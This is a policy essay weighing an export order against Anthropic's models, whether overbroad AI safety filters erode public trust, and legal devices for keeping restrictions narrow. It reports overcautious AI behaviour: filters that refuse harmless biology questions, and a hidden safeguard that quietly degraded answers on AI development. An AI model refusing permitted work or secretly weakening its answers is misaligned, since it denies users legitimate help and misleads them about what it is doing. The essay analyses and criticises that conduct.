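The June order drew criticism from groups that seldom agree about regulation. The EFF, the digital-rights group that fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s, argued that AI policy should be no more burdensome than necessary to protect the public. It objected that the government had singled out Anthropic while other companies' models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing, and argued that limits on access to software are limits on speech. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute judged the order against four principles: people should know the rules, know them in advance, face only officials with clear legal authority, and receive the same treatment as others in the same position.

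Defenders of fast action reply that writing a regulation takes months, while a working bypass can spread in an afternoon, and that explaining the weakness publicly could help attackers. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, accepted in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that uncontrolled access to AI is dangerous and that no technical fix is permanent. He was not enthusiastic about the order, because strict controls also drive buyers to foreign competitors, but he saw no clearly better choice. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

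An emergency excuses some departures from Frazier's principles more easily than others. It can excuse secrecy about the technique, but officials could have published the legal grounds and the general nature of the danger without helping attackers. Officials cannot warn a company about a weakness nobody has found, but they can say in advance what kind of weakness would lead them to act. An emergency does not give officials legal authority that Congress withheld.

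The case for treating the models equally depends on a disputed fact. EFF wrote that nothing about Mythos was uniquely dangerous, while Anthropic described Mythos 5's abilities as greater than any other model's. If Anthropic was right, Fable 5 with weak safeguards was not comparable to GPT-5.5, and the government had some reason to treat it differently. The four members of Congress were right to ask the department whether it had tested all models against the same standard, and the department could have answered in a classified briefing without delaying the order.

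Flexible powers also affect companies that never receive a letter. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary testing and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence anyway. By the end of the month OpenAI had, at the government's request, released its next model only to a small group of partners. Kessler said in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. He evidently considered this an advantage, and the threat may well persuade a careless developer to cooperate, but a company must now also consider it when deciding whether to refuse an unreasonable request. Londono, also at Cato, warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to punish AI companies has few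 clear limits.

The need to act quickly is a better defence of the order's first few days than of its breadth. Rasser, a critic of the order who wants Congress to create a dedicated power for such cases, would allow a temporary order after a 72-hour review but require written findings within 30 days. The June order ended well within 30 days, so even by his standard its length was not the main problem. Under his proposal, however, a narrow bypass would lead to a repair and closer monitoring, and the government would have to prove its claim before restricting anything more.

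## Whether overreach damages trust in safety arguments

Restrictions that go too far harm the people they block, such as the student who asked about prions and the Canadian programmers who lost access to Fable 5 in June. Some critics also expect such restrictions to make people stop believing safety warnings, including accurate ones. If that happens, a company that blocks too much today could make a necessary measure harder to adopt later.

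The argument has four premises:

1. People notice overreach.
2. They blame it on bad faith or poor judgement.
3. They extend the blame from the company or government responsible to advocates of AI safety in general.
4. The lost support costs more safety than the extra reach gained.

Showing that an overbroad filter made people angry establishes only the beginning of the case that overreach damages trust in safety arguments. If each of the four premises in that case had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 24%.

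### What people noticed and whom they blamed

People can notice a restriction that affects hardly anyone. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard on AI development to affect very little of Fable 5's traffic, but critics soon found it in the system card. Goldman reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and researchers who oppose its closed models. But Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, did not focus on the restrictions when he wrote about Fable 5, which he found considerably better than nearly every other public model he had used.

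The critics disagreed about what the overreach revealed. Andrej Karpathy, by then an Anthropic employee, treated the oversensitive filters as something the company could tune over time. Nathan Lambert suspected a commercial motive only behind the hidden safeguard. Secrecy and inconsistency, rather than breadth alone, led him to accuse the company of bad faith. This weakens the claim that any overbroad block damages trust.

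Some critics had formed their views before Fable 5. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, wrote that he had argued for eight months that things were heading this way. Fable 5 seems to have confirmed his view that concentrating such capabilities slows science. Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in the year about quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That experience may have made some of them quicker to suspect concealment.

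Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, came closest to stating the whole argument. In a post that Goldman quotes, he wrote that Anthropic's "secret sabotage" policy had greatly improved the standing of the argument that talk of AI safety is "hype" meant to excuse monopolistic behaviour by AI companies. Ball was describing how one company's policy could affect the reputation of all of them. He was not endorsing the hype argument, and his comment is one observer's judgement, not a measurement of what people came to believe.

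Lambert blamed Anthropic rather than safety in general. He called the company "anti-safety", a complaint that only someone who thinks safety matters would make, and wrote that he builds models because he wants the transition to very powerful AI to go well.

Other writers do treat safety advocates as a single body. Matthew Petti's essay *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, published by Reason on 22 September, puts AI companies and the people most afraid of them in the same camp. Petti argues that both hold an almost religious belief that superintelligence will soon supplant humanity, and that they are pushing to keep AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly in the name of protecting people from it. A day earlier, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described developers, wealthy donors, safety researchers and journalism programmes as one "reinforcing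 system". On this account, companies commission evaluations, the evaluators publicise alarming incidents, and the resulting fear gives evaluators and regulators more power.

Both texts show that people extend blame across the movement, but mostly for reasons that predate Fable 5. Petti starts with effective altruism, a philosophical movement that influenced the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Foundation for Freedom Online starts with social media, and objects that people who once sought to limit political speech on Facebook now advise on AI. Its essay is better evidence for the third premise than Petti's, because it shows distrust of one set of restrictions carrying over to another field when the same people are involved.

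Both writers object partly to how broad the restrictions are. Petti warns that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of the technology needed to defend against harmful uses of AI. But a writer who already considers the movement an ideology or a grab for power would probably object to narrow rules too, so narrowing them might not win over either writer.

These reactions cannot show how many members of the public lost trust. People who comment on a system card within hours of its release are unusually interested in AI and often build models for a living. People who did not mind the safeguard had little reason to post, and the comments do not show how much their writers trusted Anthropic beforehand. Still, a small group's loss of trust can matter, because a measure can fail if the officials and researchers who help draft rules lose confidence in safety arguments, even though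 most voters have never heard of Fable 5.

### Research on false alarms

Tornado warnings provide much better data on how people respond to excessive caution. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Forecasters have long worried that these false alarms will lead people to ignore warnings.

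The strongest evidence for this "cry wolf" effect comes from tornado casualties. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The evidence is indirect, because casualty figures do not show who heard a warning and ignored it.

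In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a severe weather event what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But 64.8% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at only 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. The frequency that people perceived did not predict what they did, so the lower rate of sheltering was apparently not due to people consciously concluding that the warnings were unreliable. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result, which was new.

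A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no cry-wolf effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, participants guessed that 39% of warnings in their area were false, while the actual share in their counties averaged about 87%. The actual share did not predict whether they had taken protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 38.3% agreed they would second-guess future warnings, but 57.9% agreed they would be more likely to listen and follow directions.

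The disagreement may come partly from what the researchers measured. Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories and predictions about themselves, which may be more flattering than their behaviour. Their sample also included few places with accurate warnings for comparison. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false.

Experiments can vary the number of false alarms directly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants used temperature forecasts and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, reducing false alarms did not significantly change compliance. *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022) cites the same experiment as evidence that stating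 a forecast's uncertainty preserves trust better than reducing false alarms. In the 2022 paper's own experiment, 489 students decided when to shelter from simulated tornadoes, and trust was highest among those who saw a percentage chance. The students were playing for points and most lived in a state where tornadoes are rare, so people in real danger might respond differently.

Mistaken refusals are easier to notice than false tornado warnings. The weather service does not tell people when a warning was false, which helps explain why they underestimate how many are. Someone whose harmless question triggers a fallback gets a notice every time and knows that the question was harmless. In that respect, refusals are more like the false alarms from the dam siren in the town of Carnation, where anyone could see afterwards that no flood had come. A resident told Nautilus that she would now wait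 to find out whether an alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore".

Lim and colleagues found that people felt much more relief and gratitude, and no more anger, when a tornado warning proved false. A chatbot's refusal to discuss measles brings no such relief. People also see some tornado warnings prove correct, whereas users may never learn that a filter stopped someone dangerous. These differences suggest that an overbroad AI filter could damage trust more than a false tornado warning does, but the weather research cannot show how much more.

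People seem to care why an alarm was false. Most of Trainor's respondents understood a false alarm as a predicted event that did not happen, and more than three-quarters of those who did also commented, without prompting, on whether the warning had been justified. This resembles Lambert's distinction between the visible filters and the hidden one. Trust also affected how many false alarms people perceived, with those who trusted their local forecasters perceiving fewer. A company with a good reputation may therefore get away with more overreach than one people already suspect.

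*Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* reports an experiment that comes closer to an overbroad rule, because it tested a warning that applied to good and bad material alike. The warning appeared above a page of search results and concerned the reputation of sources in general. People who saw it rated the trustworthiness of accurate results at 2.47, compared with 2.72 among those who saw no warning. A milder notice, which said only that results were changing quickly, had no effect. An indiscriminate warning can therefore reduce trust in accurate information, but the experiment did not measure trust in whoever issued the warning.

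None of these studies tested an AI company's safety claims or varied the suspected motive behind a warning. The National Weather Service, for example, is not generally suspected of issuing tornado warnings to hold back a competitor. A direct test could show people the same refusal with different explanations, such as an imprecise filter, a secret policy or a commercial interest. Researchers could then measure how much participants believed a later warning from the same company, and one from an unconnected university to see whether distrust extends to other sources.

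### An invented example of trust lost and regained

Imagine a listener who thinks there is an 80% chance that a company warns about AI in good faith. She then learns that it has restricted far more than its stated reason covers. She would expect to see such overreach in 30% of companies acting in good faith and 70% of those acting in bad faith.

Out of 100 companies like this one, 80 act in good faith and 24 of them overreach. The other 20 act in bad faith and 14 of them overreach. The listener is looking at one of these 38 companies, so her belief in its good faith falls to

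24 ÷ (24 + 14) = about 63%.

The company then apologises. She thinks an apology is 1.5 times as likely from a company acting in good faith as from one that isn't, so she multiplies the 24 by 1.5 and gets 36. Her belief in its good faith rises to 36 ÷ (36 + 14) = 72%, which recovers about half of the lost trust.

Different assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption changed | Belief before | After overreach | After apology |
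|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 63% | 72% |
| She starts out suspicious | 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Overreach occurs in 60% of good-faith cases | 80% | 77% | 84% |
| Overreach occurs in 10% of good-faith cases | 80% | 36% | 46% |
| Both kinds of company are equally likely to apologise | 80% | 63% | 63% |

The result depends mostly on how much more often companies acting in bad faith overreach than companies acting in good faith, and not on how annoying the restriction is. If she knows that even careful companies cannot yet build a precise biology filter, she expects most of them to block too much, so she learns little about a company's motives from an overbroad filter. The apology then leaves her more trusting than she was at the start. A hidden restriction is different, because she may think that few companies acting in good faith would use one.

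An apology restores less trust if a dishonest company would have made the same one. Anthropic apologised for hiding its safeguard only after a public backlash, when a company acting in bad faith would also have had good reason to apologise. Making the safeguard visible was stronger evidence of good faith, because it gave up the secrecy that critics had objected to. Even so, Lambert wrote in a note added to his Interconnects essay that the change "does not fully address the trust that has been broken". To restore the listener's belief to 80%, an apology would have to be more than twice as likely from a company acting in good faith than from one acting in bad faith (70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3 times).

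Repeated overreach does more damage, but not always in proportion to the number of cases. A second, unrelated case would reduce her belief from 63% to 42% if the company had not apologised. A thousand wrong refusals by the same filter may all result from one decision, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and a listener who counts each one separately will become far too suspicious.

The example can also show when distrust of a company spreads to independent safety researchers. Suppose the listener also began 80% confident that one such researcher was acting in good faith. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the researcher has the same motives as the company, her confidence falls only to about 78%. If she thinks the chance is nine in ten, it falls to about 65%, nearly as low as her confidence in the company. Petti and the Foundation for Freedom Online encourage readers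 to make the second assumption. Its accuracy depends on the researcher. The listener has good reason to reject it if the researcher takes no money from AI companies and has criticised them in public.

The listener might also reach a third explanation, that the company is sincere but bad at judging danger. In that case, better predictions and more precise filters would help, but an apology for its motives would not.

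### Worry about AI and trust in those who restrict it

Surveys do not show the drop in public worry that we would expect if overreach were persuading people that the dangers of AI are hype. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults from 22 to 28 June, within weeks of Fable 5's launch and the government's export order, and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% in 2025. The only large change in Pew's figures came between 2022 and 2023, when the share rose from 38% to 52%.

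Polls from the autumn also found widespread worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults in late September and found that 64% thought so, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them.

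This is good evidence that the public has not dismissed the danger, but weak evidence about trust. People can worry about what AI, or the people using it, might do without trusting those who offer to prevent it, just as someone can fear that a bridge will collapse and also think that the engineer inspecting it is incompetent or corrupt.

In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. These figures total about 119%, so at least about 19% of adults must hold both views. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Trust in businesses is also low. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% of respondents to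 a Bentley University and Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

Distrust of companies may increase support for safety rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and someone who thinks Anthropic abuses its own filters has an extra reason to want such standards. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. So a company that overreaches could lose support for its own restrictions while strengthening the case for outside regulation. The third premise would then be false for many people, even if it were true of some commentators.

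CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People who favour moderate rules might well turn against a broad ban, and general survey questions about regulation would not reveal this in advance.

National averages can also hide political differences. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Such a gap could make safety measures partisan, as some advocates feared in 2024. But the figures do not show that overreach caused the gap. A backlash against safety arguments should have reduced conservative concern, which hardly changed.

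A better test would be to ask the same people, before and after a known case of overreach, how much they believed warnings from the company responsible and from others. None of these polls did that. Pew's June survey came at the right time but measured feelings towards AI, so it could have missed a sharp fall in trust in Anthropic.

### Weighing lost support against extra reach

Overreach might be worthwhile even if some people lose trust. Suppose a broad filter prevents 2 more units of harm than a narrow one. A proposed safety law would prevent 100 units and has a 50% chance of passing. If anger about the broad filter lowers that chance to 47%, the law's expected benefit falls by 3 units, and the broad filter does more harm than good. If the chance falls only to 49%, the expected benefit falls by 1 unit, and the broad filter is still better than the narrow one.

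A small loss of political support can therefore outweigh a filter's extra benefit if the law would do much more good than the filter. But it is hard to know whether any support was lost. The backlash did not stop Illinois's AI safety act, which became law less than a month after Fable 5's launch. It might still have weakened proposals elsewhere, and one state's decision is too little evidence to tell a fall of three percentage points from no fall.

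Tornado research is unusual because it uses casualties to measure the harm from both false alarms and inadequate warning. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the amount of advance warning affected casualties about equally. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse. Since 2012 the service has put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms, and according to Lim and colleagues it has also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given less notice. Simmons still told The Christian Science Monitor that he saw merit in reducing false alarms. There is no reason to expect the same balance for AI, where the harm from failing to block one request could range from nothing to a pandemic.

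### When doing too little destroys trust

A restriction can also lose public trust by being too narrow. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) surveyed people in a tornado-prone region about their warning system's errors, both false alarms and missed tornadoes. People who thought the system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less and were less likely to say they would act on a future warning. If a company's narrow filter let through a request that led to an attack, the public would have good reason to doubt the company's next assurance.

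Missed disasters may damage trust more than unnecessary precautions do. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière in 1976 and 1977 with failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019. No eruption followed the evacuation, but people later judged it justified, while the failures to warn brought lasting criticism. However, people living beside a restless volcano can often see why officials are worried, whereas a nurse whose question about a blood test triggers a biology filter sees no sign of danger.

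The size of the two losses does not settle the matter, because overreach is certain once a company adopts a broad filter, while the disaster may never happen. Suppose that overreach costs a company 5 points of public trust and a disaster would cost it 60. If the company cared only about trust, it should choose the broad filter only if the narrow one would raise the chance of disaster by more than about 8 percentage points:

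5 ÷ 60 = 0.083.

Few filters could change the chance of a catastrophe that much, so with these figures concern for trust favours the narrow filter. But a company should care about more than trust. If the disaster would kill a million people, a filter that lowers its probability by a tenth of a percentage point saves a thousand lives on average. If a broad filter lowers the risk by that much, saving those lives is a much better reason to use it than protecting the company's reputation.

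If the public blamed a narrow rule for letting a disaster happen, legislators would find it hard to defend any narrow rule afterwards, including good ones. If Robert Higgs's ratchet effect applied, much broader powers would follow. Anyone who wants to avoid overreach in the long run therefore has a reason to make sure today's narrow restrictions are strong enough to work.

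## Ways to keep a restriction narrow

Legislators and companies can write limits into a restriction so that it stays effective against one danger without restricting other activity. Most of these limits are older than AI, and their record in other fields shows where each tends to fail.

### Purpose limitation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The principle of purpose limitation bars it from later using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes, unless the person consents or a law allows it. To judge compatibility, the organisation must consider how close the two purposes are, how it obtained the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people and what safeguards it has. A gym that records members' heart rates to plan their training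 could use the readings to check that its monitors work, but it couldn't sell them to a life insurer without the members' consent.

An AI company under the same rule could keep flagged biology requests to look for weapon-makers, but it couldn't search them for people building rival models. The GDPR would not stop the company from adding a new topic to its filter, because the law covers personal data, not what a chatbot refuses. A legislature could apply the same principle to classifiers by requiring companies to state what each one is for and to make a new public decision before using it for anything else.

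Whether a limit holds depends largely on where it is written. In 2020 Singapore's government promised that data from its contact-tracing app would be used only to trace coronavirus infections. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could already demand the data under the criminal procedure code, which the promise did not override. Parliament then passed a law limiting police use to seven kinds of serious crime. Germany's law on lorry tolls is harder to get round, because it forbids anyone to hand over, use or seize toll records under any other law.

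Legislators can change even a well-drafted limit. The EU set up Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, to work out which country should handle each claim. Since 2015 police have also been able to search it when investigating serious crimes. Legislators added that purpose publicly, so this was not function creep. A purpose limit can do little more than make people ask for permission before extending a system's use. It does even less if the original purpose is vague, since "preventing misuse" would cover almost any filter a company might add.

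### The proportionality test on an invented rule

Courts in Germany, Canada, Britain and many other countries test restrictions on rights for proportionality. They ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure can help achieve it, whether the measure is necessary, and whether its benefits justify its harm.

Suppose a government wants to prevent biological attacks, so it orders AI companies to collect a passport scan from anyone who asks about microbes. Twenty million people ask such questions each year. Of their requests, 100 are dangerous, and the rule stops 90 of those.

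- **Suitability.** The rule passes easily, because it only has to help somewhat. It would fail if every weapon-maker could simply switch to a downloadable model.
- **Necessity.** The court looks for a milder rule that works as well. One candidate requires a passport only for questions about growing or altering 60 listed pathogens. It affects 200,000 people and stops 88 dangerous requests.
- **Balance.** The broad rule stops 2 more dangerous requests than the milder one and takes passport scans from 19.8 million more people, or 9.9 million for each extra request stopped.

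A strict judge would let the broad rule pass the necessity step, because the narrow rule scores 88 and the broad one 90. Defenders of a broad measure can nearly always claim that it is slightly more effective than a narrow one, so the decision mostly depends on the last step. There the judge must decide how many passport scans are justified to stop one dangerous request, and reasonable judges will disagree.

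Courts do sometimes strike down a security measure under this test. In 2009 the British Treasury barred the country's financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court overturned the order in 2013. The majority found that the danger came from Iranian banks in general and that the Treasury had not justified singling out this one. The EFF made a similar complaint about the June order against Anthropic, though American courts would apply different tests.

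Bank Mellat waited nearly four years to win its case, and many AI restrictions would be obsolete after that long. Judges also need figures like the 90 and 88 in the example, and often only the government or company defending the restriction has them.

### Triggers tied to demonstrated capability

A restriction can also apply only once there is evidence that a model is dangerous. In their safety frameworks, the leading AI companies name a capability, test for it, and promise particular safeguards once a model has it. Unlike a compute threshold, this kind of rule doesn't cover more developers just because computing gets cheaper. Anthropic used a compute threshold in its June framework but suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later, because developers may come to need less computation to train a dangerous model.

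Capability triggers work badly when the tests are inconclusive. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant level. It also blocked most biology requests in Fable 5 while judging that the model fell short of the higher danger level. This caution is defensible, but it means restricting a model until danger can be ruled out, rather than only when danger is found. A company that does this will restrict more as its tests become less informative, even if its models are no more dangerous.

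Companies can also rewrite their own triggers. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists one version in 2023, one in 2024, two in 2025 and five between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy and others loosened it. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its stricter security standard, it changed the standard so that it no longer had to withstand some threats from sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause training whenever Anthropic's safeguards were not ready, and made stopping depend partly on what competitors do.

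Other developers revised their triggers too. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, and said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. These opposite decisions on closely related dangers suggest that the choice of triggers depends heavily on each company's judgement.

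Some revision is necessary because researchers discover new dangers and better tests. The May 2025 change is harder to defend because of its timing. A company could avoid that problem by applying each new trigger only to models it has not yet begun to test.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless legislators renew it. To get it renewed, supporters have to make their case again, ideally after the emergency that prompted the measure has passed and with evidence of how it has worked.

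The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and renewed the other two. One of those allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other allowed orders for business records. Congress extended these two nine times between 2005 and 2019, including short extensions to allow more debate. They lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on another renewal.

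Only two of the nine extensions narrowed the powers much. The 2006 law let recipients of business-records orders challenge them in court, and the 2015 law stopped the government from using the orders to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The 2015 deadline gave critics a vote, but most of them would not have known about the bulk collection if Edward Snowden had not revealed it in 2013. The 2006 negotiations also produced the duty to report on delayed-notice warrants, even though that power had no expiry date.

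Renewal can also widen a power. In 2024 Congress renewed section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The renewal restricted how FBI staff could search the results but expanded the group of businesses that must assist. In Britain, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974. Parliament kept renewing or replacing the Act for about 25 years, then moved much of its content into a permanent law in 2000.

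These powers are famous partly because they lasted, so legislators probably renew security powers less often than these cases suggest. Still, the cases suggest that a sunset clause is more likely to lead to occasional amendments than to end a security power.

Sunset clauses can also limit other kinds of measures. The Cato Institute notes that the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would override certain state AI laws for only three years. A sunset clause for an AI filter would have to specify what evidence a renewal requires, because if no attack happens before the deadline, supporters can say the filter worked and critics can say it was unnecessary.

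### Checking people instead of questions

Unlike these devices, trusted access helps a company that receives the same question from a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker, because it uses information about the person asking. Anthropic describes its Life Sciences Verification Program as giving life science professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. A virologist in the programme might get an answer that an anonymous user of the same model would not.

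Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose a fuller system for biological AI tools, based on the checks that banks make on customers to prevent money laundering. It has three tiers:

1. **Institutions vouch for people.** Researchers apply through a university, hospital, company or similar body, which checks their identity and purpose and takes responsibility for them. The company or laboratory hosting the tool decides which institutions to trust.
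2. **Software screens the results.** It compares each generated sequence with known pathogens. The host can freeze a suspicious result while somebody reviews it.
3. **The host monitors behaviour over time.** It looks for activity that doesn't fit the user's stated purpose. A person has to review the case before the host suspends anyone.

The tiers depend on one another. For example, a researcher registered to develop influenza vaccines may generate sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software flags them, and a reviewer lets the work continue. If someone registered to study mitochondrial genomes generates the same sequences, the mismatch leads to a closer investigation. The software could not distinguish the two cases from the sequences alone.

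The proposal is an untested design, and the customer checks at banks on which it is modeled have a discouraging record. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Such checks may still deter crimes that these figures don't capture, and a biology host would have far fewer users to watch than a bank.

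Suppose 100,000 scientists have a legitimate need for a blocked model, and 10,000 of them have no institution behind them. If the programme admits 95% of the affiliated scientists and 30% of the unaffiliated ones, it wrongly excludes 4,500 people from the first group and 7,000 from the second. That total of 11,500 is far fewer than the 100,000 excluded without the programme, but unaffiliated scientists would make up 61% of those shut out, despite being only a tenth of those with a need.

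### When the check becomes the restriction

Trusted access narrows a restriction if it opens something that was closed to everyone, but broadens it if a company applies it to something people could already use. *Know Your Scientist* does some of each. Feldman and colleagues present their system as an alternative to crude filters, but they also want hosts of existing services such as AlphaFold Server, which predicts protein structures, to adopt it. Someone who uses such a service today without an institutional affiliation would then have to find a sponsor.

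Feldman and colleagues argue that people outside institutions have little reason to use tools that can design a pandemic pathogen, and that most designs are useless without a laboratory anyway. They would also require less of people who use weaker tools. Their argument is a good reason to check credentials for the most dangerous tools, but it would be a poor reason to check a student's before answering what a prion is. A company that already has a checking system may be tempted to apply it even to questions like that.

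Other parts of the proposal could broaden the restriction. Institutions could sponsor outsiders but would risk their own access if a guest misbehaved, so many would probably refuse. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal as a further sign of risk, although the university's lawyers might only be cautious. Hosts would also share lists of people they had excluded, so one company's mistake could lead every other host to exclude the same scientist. These problems are more serious because, under the proposal, access is "a privilege, not a right", which leaves an excluded person little ground for appeal.

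Hosts would also turn away anyone on certain government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added companies such as Huawei to that list for reasons unrelated to biology. A check adopted to prevent biological weapons would therefore also enforce trade policy.

Checks on customers can lead to over-compliance, as they have in banking. In 2013 Barclays cited the risk of money laundering when it moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which many Somali families relied on for money from relatives abroad. A small chance of a large fine could outweigh the bank's modest profit from serving these customers, even if it did not think most of them were criminals. An AI company might make the same calculation about serving scientists in poor countries.

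Governments can also interfere with the list of trusted users. The White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. If a government can freeze the list, scientists not yet on it remain blocked however good their credentials. A right of appeal would help people the company rejects by mistake, and purpose limitation could stop it from using their identity records for anything else, but neither would help much against a freeze.

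### Two drafts of a power to block models

Anthropic has twice described how a government might block a dangerous model without gaining control over AI in general. Its June 2026 framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that each year either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies this would cover.

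The second text is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October. It differs considerably from the framework, although Anthropic said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" it (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026).

| | June framework | October draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Named dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
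| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing reports, inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | Several options, including an agency or a court | A federal court, after a petition from the Commerce Department |
| Outside evaluators | Possible licensing, ratings and random assignment | Evaluators certify themselves and register with the department |
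| State laws | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides some rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

Anthropic's framework lists "safeguards against overreach". One would require the agency to sue instead of imposing penalties itself. Another would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk and let it respond only to listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding that a model was too dangerous. A third would require it to treat equally capable models alike, which would rule out punishing a developer for an unrelated quarrel. Anthropic offered these as options that legislators could combine, and admitted there was much room for debate.

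The October draft limits the government more tightly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would have to make its own detailed case to the court, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

An evaluator might find that a model gives trained chemists serious help with a biological weapon, and think an attack within two years is fairly likely, but know of no particular plot. That finding would itself be grounds for action under the framework, but under the October draft a government lawyer would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and might well fail.

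The October draft gives the federal government narrow powers but places broad limits on states. Hashim reports that it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the Commerce Department would be the only federal body able to suspend a model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the government could repeat its June order against Fable 5 without meeting any of the new conditions, so the bill's narrow powers would not protect developers from overreach while officials could still use broader ones.

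Cimino conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the draft, that staff had gone beyond their task, and that this wording was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He added that the company's position on regulation had not changed.

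### Is a casualty threshold too permissive?

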